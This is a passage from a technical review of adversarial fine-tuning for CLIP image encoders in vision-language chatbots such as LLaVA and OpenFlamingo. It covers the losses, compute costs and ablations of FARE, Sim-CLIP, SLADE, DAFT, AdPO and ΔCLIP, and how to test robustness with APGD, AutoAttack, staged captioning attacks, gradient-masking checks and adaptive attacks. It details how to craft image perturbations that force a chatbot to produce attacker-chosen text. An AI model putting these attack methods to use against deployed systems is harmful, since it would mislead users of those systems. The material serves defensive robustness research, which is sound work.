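FARE's 24 units are eight times the compute of an ordinary training step, so its fine-tuning takes 8 × 0.02% = 0.16% of CLIP's original training compute. Including CLIP's text encoder, which this count leaves out, would slightly increase the original training compute and so slightly reduce FARE's share.

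The attack accounts for about four fifths of the computation in both methods. Sim-CLIP removes the frozen copy but processes the clean image with gradients, so it uses about 8% more computation than FARE. Cutting the attack to two steps would reduce FARE's computation from 24 units to 8, but such a short attack may leave the encoder poorly trained.

### Replacing the encoder

To install Sim-CLIP, Hossain and Imteaj replace only the CLIP encoder inside OpenFlamingo or LLaVA. LLaVA's projection layers, OpenFlamingo's resampler and both language models keep their weights, so the chatbot needs no new training data or retraining. One encoder can also serve several systems. In the supplement to SLADE, Hossain and Imteaj put the same kind of encoder into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without retraining it.

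The swap works because both systems were trained to use features from a frozen, public CLIP, and the hardened encoder still produces similar features for ordinary images.

A mismatch in image size is easy to miss. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on 224 by 224 pixel images, while LLaVA-1.5 normally takes 336 by 336, as *Double Visual Defense* notes. ViT-L/14 cuts images into squares 14 pixels wide, so the smaller image gives 16 × 16 = 256 patch vectors and the larger one gives 24 × 24 = 576. LLaVA's projection layers process each vector separately and the language model accepts any number of them, so the system still runs on the smaller image, but with less visual detail.

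Resolution matters most for small print. In *Double Visual Defense*, LLaVA with the original CLIP scored 37.0 with the 224-pixel encoder and 46.1 with the 336-pixel encoder on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. The two figures come from separate evaluations, but LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 26.2 in the first and 27.1 in the second, so differences in test procedure probably explain little of the gap. Someone who installs a 224-pixel robust encoder in a 336-pixel chatbot should compare it with the original CLIP at both sizes. Otherwise they may blame robust training for a loss that comes from lower resolution.

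### Why the patch vectors become steadier too

FARE's loss covers only the class token, while LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the patch vectors. Stabilizing the class token also stabilizes the patch vectors, probably because of the encoder's structure.

ViT-L/14 processes an image in 24 layers. At each layer, attention gives every vector a weighted average of information from all the others, so the final class token depends on the patch vectors that leave layer 23. LLaVA uses those same vectors as its image features. If an attack shifts them, the class token usually shifts too, and the loss rises. Training can lower the loss by making the patch vectors shift less under attack.

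The connection is weaker for OpenFlamingo, which uses the patch vectors after the last layer. These vectors can no longer affect the class token, so the loss does not constrain them directly. They still benefit because they are computed from layer-23 vectors that have become steadier, and because the last layer applies the same weights to patches as to the class token.

Neither connection is a guarantee, because an average can stay the same while its parts change. Suppose two patches contribute equally to the class token, and the same entry is 4 in one patch's vector and 6 in the other's. If an attack changes these values to 1 and 9, their average is still 5, but a language model that reads both patches gets very different numbers. The training attack searches for changes that move the class token, so it isn't directed toward perturbations that change the patch vectors but not their average.

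Such perturbations probably weren't a large problem in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, since adding the patch vectors to the loss didn't help. An attacker who computes gradients through the whole chatbot can still look for them.

### SLADE's two levels

Captions from a robust encoder may be broadly right but vague, for example "a table of food" for a tray with a sandwich and fries. Hossain and Imteaj designed SLADE to keep such details under attack while preserving the overall meaning of the image. Its loss has a patch-level part, which aligns local regions of the clean and attacked images, and a global part, which aligns the images as wholes. A weight λ sets the balance:

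$$L_{\mathrm{SLADE}}=\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{patch}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{global}}.$$

The loss uses only the global part at λ = 0 and only the patch part at λ = 1. To choose the value, Hossain and Imteaj trained ViT-L/14 for one pass at 4/255 and scored captions for 500 attacked COCO images. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both did best at λ = 0.6, and scores fell toward either end. The global part alone did worse than the mixture, which gives some support to the idea that a summary-only loss misses something. However, CIDEr scores are a rough test of fine detail because they compare the output with human captions, which are often brief.

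They also compared two patch sizes:

| Patch size | LLaVA, unaltered | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, unaltered | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 124.5 | 98.2 | 78.5 | 54.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 123.8 | 97.6 | 78.1 | 53.5 |

SLADE must divide the image separately for its patch-level loss, because the squares tested are 16 or 32 pixels wide, while the encoder's own patches in ViT-L/14 are 14 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image contains 196 of the smaller squares but only 49 of the larger ones. Hossain and Imteaj chose the larger squares because they need less memory and computation and the scores barely differ. The gaps are less than one CIDEr point, which could easily be chance with 500 images. If preserving fine detail depended strongly on comparing small regions, using four times as many should have helped more.

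The last ablation varied the learning rate and weight decay together. To save computation, Hossain and Imteaj used the smaller ViT-B/32, trained at 2/255, and stopped after 1,000 updates.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | **31.8%** | **23.3%** |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 31.1% | 18.2% |

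They conclude that SLADE is sensitive to both learning rate and weight decay. It can't be sensitive to weight decay here, because the decay shrinks the weights by at most 0.01% over 1,000 updates in any of these runs. The differences in results must come from the learning rate or from chance, and the results for the two best learning rates differ by only 0.2 points.

The column for unaltered images is strange. The original ViT-B/32 scores 62.2% on ImageNet in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, so every SLADE run seems to have lost half its accuracy within 1,000 updates. In that time, a weight can move by about 0.001 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and by about 1 at 10⁻³. The larger change is enough to ruin a pretrained network, so it is hard to see why both runs would end at 31%. Something common to all four runs, such as the way the test scored images, may have caused that figure. The ablation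 is therefore weak evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁵, and FARE's longer experiment is a better reason to use it.

### Models that trained their own encoder

Many chatbots don't contain the public CLIP. Some use a different encoder, and a Sim-CLIP encoder may not have the right number of weights to replace it. Others start from CLIP but keep training it together with the language model. A Sim-CLIP encoder will load into these, but its features resemble those of the public CLIP, while the language model has been trained on the features of the updated encoder.

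It then makes sense to start from the encoder inside the finished chatbot. FARE's method is easy to apply to this encoder, using a frozen copy of it to supply the targets. The method doesn't need a text encoder, but it does need access to the weights, so only the owner of a closed model can use it.

Matching the old features may not be enough. The loss penalizes all changes of the same size in a vector equally, but some may have no effect on the language model's output and others a large one. Three more recent methods add text to the training, each involving more of the system than the last.

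### Adding captions to the target

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep FARE's loss and add a second one based on captions. They argue that attacks on chatbots break the link between image and text, and that a loss on image features alone doesn't protect this link enough. Several of them had earlier developed PMG-AFT, which uses class labels.

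Their method, DAFT, trains on COCO photographs with captions that people wrote. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns each batch of captions into vectors. For an attacked image z, let t₊ be its own caption and t₋ the wrong caption in the batch whose vector is closest to the image's. The caption loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{sem}}=\max\left(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_+))+a,\ 0\right).$$

The caption loss reaches zero once the right caption beats the closest wrong one by a margin a, set to 0.2. The total loss adds FARE's squared distance to this term with a weight of 0.5, and the attack maximises this total.

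Suppose the attacked image has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.20 with the closest wrong one. With a margin of 0.20, the loss is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.15, so the encoder learns from the comparison. A caption about an unrelated scene might have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the image. The result would then be 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.02 = −0.03, which the formula replaces with zero, so the encoder would learn nothing.

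Batch size matters more here than in FARE, because the batch supplies the wrong captions. Wang and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 128 and got the best robustness at 64. A small batch may contain no wrong caption that is hard to tell from the right one. In a large batch, the closest wrong caption may describe the image almost as well as the right one, so the loss pushes the image's embedding away from a good description.

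One ablation is hard to explain. When they used the least similar caption as the wrong one, the encoder had almost no robustness, which they attribute to the caption loss reaching zero too early. But FARE's part of the loss would still have applied, and in another run that part alone produced a robust encoder. Their explanation works only if the ablation used just the caption loss.

DAFT updates only the image encoder, so the developer installs it exactly as they would FARE. It adds little training time because the text encoder processes each caption once and isn't used in the attack's repeated passes through the image encoder. Wang and colleagues trained each model on two A100 GPUs and report 162 seconds per batch for DAFT and 159 for FARE. At that speed, 40,000 updates would take more than ten weeks, so the unit is probably a misprint, but the ratio still puts the overhead at about 2%.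 The need for good captions is a larger practical burden. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on models without CLIP.

### Training through a small language model

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026, a different group from LLaVA's developers) trains the encoder on what a language model writes about the image. It adapts preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

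For each ImageNet picture, AdPO first makes an attacked copy with ten PGD steps, using FARE's distance to the original encoder's features. The chatbot then describes both pictures. Its description of the clean one, y_w, becomes the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked one, y_l, becomes the rejected answer, so no one has to write labels. With π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π_ref for that of the frozen copy, the first loss is

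$$L_{\mathrm{PIO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid z)}\right).$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the clean description becomes more likely for the clean image, or the misleading description becomes less likely for the attacked image.

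When the attack fails, this loss works against robustness. If both descriptions are "a cat on a sofa", the loss still rewards the encoder for making that description less likely for the attacked image. Liu and colleagues write that there is no preference to learn in this case and so no update. That is true of ordinary preference optimisation, where both answers respond to the same input, but here the inputs differ.

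A second loss corrects this by training the model to give the clean description when it sees the attacked image. If p_t is the probability of the description's t-th token (a word or part of a word), then

$$L_{\mathrm{AIO}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t.$$

The gradient of log p_t is the gradient of p_t divided by p_t. The stop-gradient factor p_t cancels that division, so training follows the gradient of p_t itself. Under a plain logarithm, a token with probability 0.01 would get a hundred times the weight it gets here, so a few unlikely words could dominate the update. Liu and colleagues chose this version because plain training on the correct answers made the encoder generalise worse.

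The total loss is the sum of the two losses, weighted equally. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to each answer's log-probability has magnitude β/2 = 0.05 for the first loss and p_t for the second. For a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.8, the second gradient is sixteen times as large, so the second loss should easily outweigh the flaw in the first when the attack has failed.

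Fine-tuning with a full-sized chatbot would take a lot of compute, since each image requires two written descriptions and several passes through the language model. Liu and colleagues instead attach ViT-L/14 to a language model with 450 million parameters, about a fifteenth the size of LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter model. The attack steps run through the image encoder alone. They train only the encoder, then install it in the full-sized LLaVA the same way as a FARE encoder. When they trained the small language model as well, the encoder did slightly worse in LLaVA, probably because the small model had adapted to the new features and the large one had not.

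They call the training cost comparable to that of earlier methods but give no training times. In their own comparison, they rate AdPO's speed as medium and FARE's as fast. They label this inference speed, but the finished encoders have the same architecture and should run equally fast, so any real difference must be in training.

Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on Qwen2.5-VL, a chatbot with its own image encoder. The original model scored 79.3 on unaltered TextVQA images. It scored 65.1 after FARE training and 79.2 after AdPO training. The recipe can therefore work outside CLIP, but FARE's feature matching damaged the model's reading of text far more than AdPO's training on descriptions did. InternVL3.5, which also has its own encoder, showed the same pattern.

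The account of this test doesn't state the attack radius or which language model was used in training. If it was Qwen2.5-VL's own, AdPO could have learned which features that model needs, an advantage it didn't have with LLaVA.

### Robust training from the start

*Double Visual Defense* trains a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the web. This takes more compute than swapping in a fine-tuned encoder, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone may make the encoder overfit to it. The attack alters images so that the model matches them to the wrong captions, and training teaches it to match them to the right ones. Half the captions come from the web and half from a language model. The text encoder is pretrained on clean data and stays frozen.

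To limit the cost, they began with small images and short attacks:

| Stage | Image size | Patches per image | Attack steps | Radius | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP processed 5.76 billion images in total during training, 2,250 times as many as FARE. But almost 90% of them were small images with a quarter of the usual number of patches, and an update with a two-step attack takes only a little over twice as much computation as an ordinary one. ΔCLIP's encoder, ViT-H/14, is about twice the size of ViT-L/14. Counting patches, attack steps and encoder size, the run took roughly as much computation as the original CLIP's training and several hundred times as much as FARE's. It lasted about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

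Their second defence applies the same idea to LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage in which the chatbot learns to answer questions about images. The attack changes each image to make the next word of the correct answer less likely, and the model learns to produce that word anyway. Every attack step now passes through the whole language model. To save memory and time, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. They also kept training the image encoder, at a twentieth of the main learning rate. The version trained at 8/255 took a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs.

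The researchers describe their models as drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA in many cases. This is reasonable when replacing both CLIP encoders or the whole LLaVA model. But ΔCLIP's image encoder can't simply go into an existing LLaVA, because the old projection layers weren't trained on its features, so the researchers trained a new LLaVA around it.

When they tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model crashed completely. They take this as a sign that adversarial pretraining has to come first. AdPO is a partial counterexample, since it starts from ordinary CLIP and trains successfully through a language model. But its attack targets the encoder's features rather than the next word, and its loss compares the model with a frozen copy. In AdPO's ablation, adversarial training without the preference method badly reduced performance on clean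 images. A developer who starts from ordinary CLIP therefore has reason to avoid plain next-word training on attacked images, even with the budget to train through the whole chatbot.

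## Testing robustness with gradient attacks

An encoder that passes the collapse checks still needs testing against attacks stronger than those it was trained on. Testing can start with the feature vectors, which take little compute to measure and don't depend on a particular task.

### How far the features move

For a clean image x and a radius ε, the worst-case cosine is

$$c_\varepsilon(x)=\min_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\cos(\phi(z),\phi(x)),$$

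and the worst-case shift is

$$s_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2.$$

Both compare the encoder with itself, so its gradient attack needs a random start.

A shift of 5 is large if the vectors of unrelated images are typically 6 apart and small if they are 50 apart. Dividing the shift by D, the median distance between unrelated images, removes this ambiguity:

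$$r_\varepsilon(x)=\frac{s_\varepsilon(x)}{D}.$$

When r is 1, a faint perturbation moves the vector as far as swapping the photograph for a different one would.

The scaling also guards against giving a collapsed encoder perfect scores. Without scaling, such an encoder has a worst-case cosine of 1 and a worst-case shift of 0, the best possible values. The rows below use vectors of length 1.

| Encoder | Cosine, clean and attacked | Shift | Cosine, unrelated images | Distance D | Ratio r |
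|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **0.20** |
| Nearly collapsed | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.063 | 0.71 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

By cosine alone, the nearly collapsed encoder looks much the better of the first two.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far attacked vectors lie from the original CLIP's clean vectors. This distance shows how well an encoder can stand in for CLIP, but it leaves the encoder's stability largely uncertain because it combines the effect of the attack with the drift from training. For TeCoA trained at 4/255, the average squared distance was 335.0 under attack and 292.7 without one. The typical distances are the square roots, 18.3 and 17.1, so the attack could have moved the vectors by as little as 1.2 or as much as 35.4. For FARE, the same arithmetic gives a range of 2.2 to 16.

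### Why a high cosine is not enough

Take a clean vector u and an attacked vector u′, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.98. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. If a and b are the unit vectors of two labels, the gap between their scores is u·(a − b), and the attack changes it by

$$|(u'-u)\cdot(a-b)|\le\|u'-u\|_2\,\|a-b\|_2.$$

If the label vectors are 0.7 apart, a shift of 0.2 can change the gap by up to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so a gap of 0.04 between the top two labels is not safe. The label is guaranteed only if the shift stays below 0.04/0.7 = 0.057, which means a cosine above 0.998.

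The attacker can change the gap by 0.14 only by moving the vector exactly along the line between the two labels. A shift of the same size in a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically change it by about 0.14/√768, or 0.005. So one encoder with a worst-case cosine of 0.98 may keep nearly all its labels while another with the same cosine loses many, depending on which directions the attacker can reach.

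A similar thing happens in chatbots. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a version of LLaVA on attacked images. Just before entering the language model, its features for clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. An attack at 8/255 still cut its average caption score from 92.1 to 43.5. The attack radius for the cosine measurement isn't stated, so the two results may come from attacks of different strengths. Even so, a cosine of 0.95 is clearly not enough to tell whether the captions will stay accurate under attack.

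### Scoring the outputs

For classification, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that keep their correct label under every attack in the test. With a set A of attacks, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf 1\big[\text{the label of } a(x_i)\text{ is correct}\big].$$

When an encoder is tested with several attacks, its robust accuracy should be calculated by taking the minimum score across attacks for each image, then averaging over images. Suppose one attack fools the encoder on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image, so the robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this image-by-image scoring in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to common mistakes in such tests.

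An encoder can also gain robust accuracy while ignoring the image. PCAM is a two-class set of medical images, and a model that always gives the same answer gets about half of them right, even under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at both radii. This probably isn't useful robustness, but it counts toward the average. At 4/255, FARE averaged 32.4% over 13 datasets and TeCoA averaged 31.9%. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

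CIDEr on attacked images measures captioning robustness and falls gradually as captions get worse. Targeted attacks are scored by success rate, and Schlarmann and colleagues count a success only if the output contains the attacker's exact text. An attack that ruins the caption without producing that text counts as a failure, so the success rate should be reported with a caption score.

### APGD and AutoAttack

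PGD depends heavily on its step size, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, and adds momentum by combining three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

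In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks whether to halve its step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the highest loss found hasn't risen since. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At a radius of 4/255, for example, the steps start at 8/255. If only 15 of the first 22 raise the loss, APGD returns to that image and continues with steps of 4/255.

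The review points scale with the length of the run, so a longer run explores with large steps for more iterations. A fresh run of 200 iterations is therefore a better test of whether 100 are enough than extending the old run.

Croce and Hein also found a problem with using cross-entropy as the attack's loss. When the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one published image classifier, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack work. CLIP multiplies its cosines by up to 100, so zero-shot classification is worth checking for the same problem.

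Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If f_y is the score of the correct class, and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{f_y-\max_{i\ne y}f_i}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}}.$$

For the cat photograph, the scores were 0.90 for cat, 0.76 for dog and 0.19 for truck, so the loss was −0.14/0.71 = −0.20. After the attack, the scores were 0.84, 0.89 and −0.10, so the loss was 0.05/0.99 = 0.05. A positive loss means the model predicted the wrong label. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change either loss.

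AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10 points. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not as the strongest attack possible.

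Schlarmann and colleagues test classification with only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, on 1,000 images per dataset. These two attacks are usually the strongest of AutoAttack's four, but the tests omit Square Attack, the only one that would still work if the gradients were misleading.

### Attacking a chatbot in stages

AutoAttack needs a fixed list of classes, which a captioning model doesn't have. The attacker can instead make the human-written captions less likely by computing gradients through the language model and encoder together. This is slow, so Schlarmann and colleagues spend most of the computation on the images that resist the attack.

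Each COCO image has five human captions. The procedure runs APGD for 100 iterations against each caption in turn at half precision (16-bit), which is fast but loses small gradients. After each run, the program computes the new caption's CIDEr score and stops attacking the image if the score is below 10. The remaining images then go through a similar attack at single precision (32-bit), which starts from the most damaging perturbation so far and uses the human caption that produced it.

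For questions about images, the procedure uses the five most common human answers and continues until the score is zero. It adds targeted attacks meant to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word".

The staged attack takes less time than the single-precision attack from Schlarmann and Hein's earlier study and does far more damage. On 200 images per dataset with OpenFlamingo at 4/255, the scores were:

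| Attack | Average time | COCO, original CLIP | COCO, FARE | VQAv2, original CLIP | VQAv2, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single attack | 5 h 8 min | 2.9 | 55.6 | 6.5 | 29.8 |
| Staged attack | 40 min | **1.1** | **21.7** | **4.1** | **21.4** |

Both attacks ruin the captions of the original, undefended CLIP, so testing on that model alone would make the earlier attack look strong enough. On FARE, however, the earlier attack leaves a caption score more than twice as high as the stronger attack does.

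Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 at 8/255, twice the training radius, with FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders that they had retrained for LLaVA's larger image size. Moving from a single APGD run to the staged attack lowered the average caption score from 39.0 to 13.0 for FARE and from 30.3 to 11.2 for Sim-CLIP, which reduced FARE's lead from almost nine points to about two. On OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, the stronger attack widened the gap instead. The encoders tied at about 23% under the single attack, but FARE scored 8.1% and Sim-CLIP 12.8% under the staged one. Comparing defences under a weak attack can therefore give misleading results.

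### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack changes the predicted labels of 60 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 40%. The other 40 images may be safe, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would change their labels. Likewise, the true worst-case score for captions is at most the score the attack found. A targeted success rate is instead a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

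A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the output. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but note that checking even modestly sized networks often takes too much computation. A proof also covers only the images someone has checked.

The evidence that an encoder is robust consists of failed attacks, and its strength depends on whether those attacks would have succeeded against a weaker encoder. Simple errors can make this evidence unreliable. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines SABRE, a defence that failed once one line of code was corrected. The paper points out that SABRE's original evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single gradient step, which should have been a warning. The evaluation also reported 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training, its comparison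 method, when the correct figure is above 90%.

### Gradient masking

A model has masked gradients if harmful inputs exist but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Suppose a model rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before encoding it. Values of 101, 102 and 103 all become 100, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But at a radius of 4/255 the attacker may raise 102 to 105, which rounds to 110. The model then receives a change of ten, when the attacker was only allowed a change of four. An attacker can get around this defence by keeping the rounding when computing the output and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

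Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its developers reported that an adversarially trained model using the encoding had 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the developers' attack, but a stronger attack of their own reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The training had used the weaker attack, so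 the model never learned to resist the stronger one.

In the Sim-CLIP+ paper, Hossain and Imteaj present gradient obfuscation as a benefit. They write that their training keeps representations consistent, "effectively obfuscating gradients", and that this makes weaknesses hard to exploit. According to Athalye and colleagues, such a defence hides its weaknesses from one kind of attacker but does not remove them.

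The phrase may well misdescribe the method. Sim-CLIP+ adds no rounding or randomness to the encoder, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training with PGD does not obfuscate gradients. An encoder that really does respond weakly to faint changes will also have small gradients. But training can also produce a model whose gradients are misleading only for the particular attack used in training. The papers don't describe Sim-CLIP's training attack clearly enough for readers to rule this out.

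The paper's jailbreak tests can't rule it out either, because their images came from substitute models and never used the defended encoder's gradients.

Malik and colleagues' results are more informative because they attacked their retrained Sim-CLIP encoder directly. Its average caption score was 85.6 on clean images, 49.4 under a single APGD run at 4/255 and 30.3 at 8/255. An attacker can clearly use gradients to find damaging images, and the damage is greater at larger radii, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. The score fell to 11.2 under the staged attack, so a single run had missed much of the possible damage. Their main comparison includes no gradient-free attack, so milder masking remains possible.

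### Checks that can expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random noise finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss, allowing larger perturbations doesn't increase an attack's success, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size don't always succeed. Many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't proof, because the signs don't cover every case, particularly in defences that add random noise inside the network. The absence of these signs is therefore only mildly reassuring, though their presence is strong evidence against a defence.

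**More iterations.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that success doesn't rise. In the SLADE supplement, Hossain and Imteaj increased it twentyfold for targeted attacks on LLaVA at 4/255, with two target texts and ten images for each:

| Encoder | Success, 1,000 iterations | Success, 20,000 iterations | CIDEr, 1,000 iterations | CIDEr, 20,000 iterations |
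|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55% | 100% | 15.1 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA | 0% | 15% | 74.3 | 63.6 |
| FARE | 0% | 0% | 88.4 | 82.7 |
| SLADE | 0% | 0% | 92.3 | 89.1 |

At 1,000 iterations, TeCoA appears to be as secure as the others, but the attack had not finished even on the undefended encoder, which should have been easy to attack. The caption scores for FARE and SLADE also kept falling, so the attack was still changing their outputs without reaching the target text.

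Twenty attempts per encoder is a small sample. If none of 20 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts per encoder with 10,000 iterations. None succeeded against FARE at 4/255, which lowers the limit to about 2%. The number of iterations also matters. At 2/255, their success rate against the original CLIP rose from 59.3% with 500 iterations to 100% with 10,000. Neither result extends to larger radii. Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on FARE mostly succeeded at 8/255.

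A gradient attack can get stuck at an image where every small change lowers the loss, even though another image within the allowed radius has a higher loss. Running the attack from several random starting points and keeping the most damaging result for each image reduces this risk. If five restarts find many more failures than one, more than five may be needed.

**Transferred attacks.** Adversarial images made on another model should reduce accuracy less than images made on the defended model itself. If they reduce it more, the defended model's gradients are misleading. This test exposed the problem in thermometer encoding, where transferred images reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack had left it at 80%.

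SLADE passes this check. In LLaVA-13B, its caption score at 4/255 was 96.3 under a direct attack, 116.3 on adversarial images made with LLaVA-7B and 114.0 on those made with OpenFlamingo. The check would be harder to pass if the substitute model were as similar to the defended model as possible, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Here, that would mean a chatbot with another adversarially fine-tuned encoder, ideally one from a second SLADE training run.

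The direct attack in that comparison may be weak. A FARE encoder kept 73% of its clean score under it (90.5 of 124.4), while LLaVA-7B with FARE kept 40% in Schlarmann and colleagues' staged test at the same radius. The original CLIP scored 17.5 in SLADE's test and 3.1 in theirs. The models differ in size, but size barely affected clean scores with FARE, so the attack is the likelier cause of these gaps.

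**Larger radii.** Accuracy should fall as the radius grows and reach the level of guessing once the attacker can turn every image grey. Plotting accuracy against the radius can also reveal plain mistakes. The SLADE supplement gives classification results for a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, which can be set beside Schlarmann and colleagues' own:

| Dataset | SLADE supplement, 2/255 | Schlarmann and colleagues, 2/255 | SLADE supplement, 8/255 | Schlarmann and colleagues, 4/255 |
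|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 57.3% | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| Cars | 30.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| Flowers | 30.2% | 31.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

The two sets of results are close at 2/255, as expected. But the supplement's results at 8/255 match the other group's at 4/255, even though doubling the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered scores by up to 23 points. Either the column is mislabeled or the attack used only half the allowed radius. SLADE's own scores in that column are in doubt for the same reason.

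### Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, at least in part, with well-known tools. The developers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is why AutoAttack alone is not enough.

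They advise using a loss whose higher values always mean a more successful attack. Distance between feature vectors doesn't meet this requirement for classification because, as the cat photograph showed, the largest shift may leave the label unchanged. Feature measures are useful for diagnosis, but testing claims about labels requires attacking the labels themselves, and testing claims about captions requires an attack through the whole chatbot.

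An attacker could target whatever these encoders' training loss leaves unconstrained. Sim-CLIP's cosine loss ignores the lengths of the vectors, so an attacker could try to change those. FARE's loss covers only the summary vector, so an attacker could aim at the patch vectors. An attacker could also pick a photograph of something else and push the attacked image's features toward that photograph's features, as Tramèr and colleagues did against several defences. This gives the attack a fixed target and avoids the zero gradient at the starting point of an attack that maximises distance from the original features.

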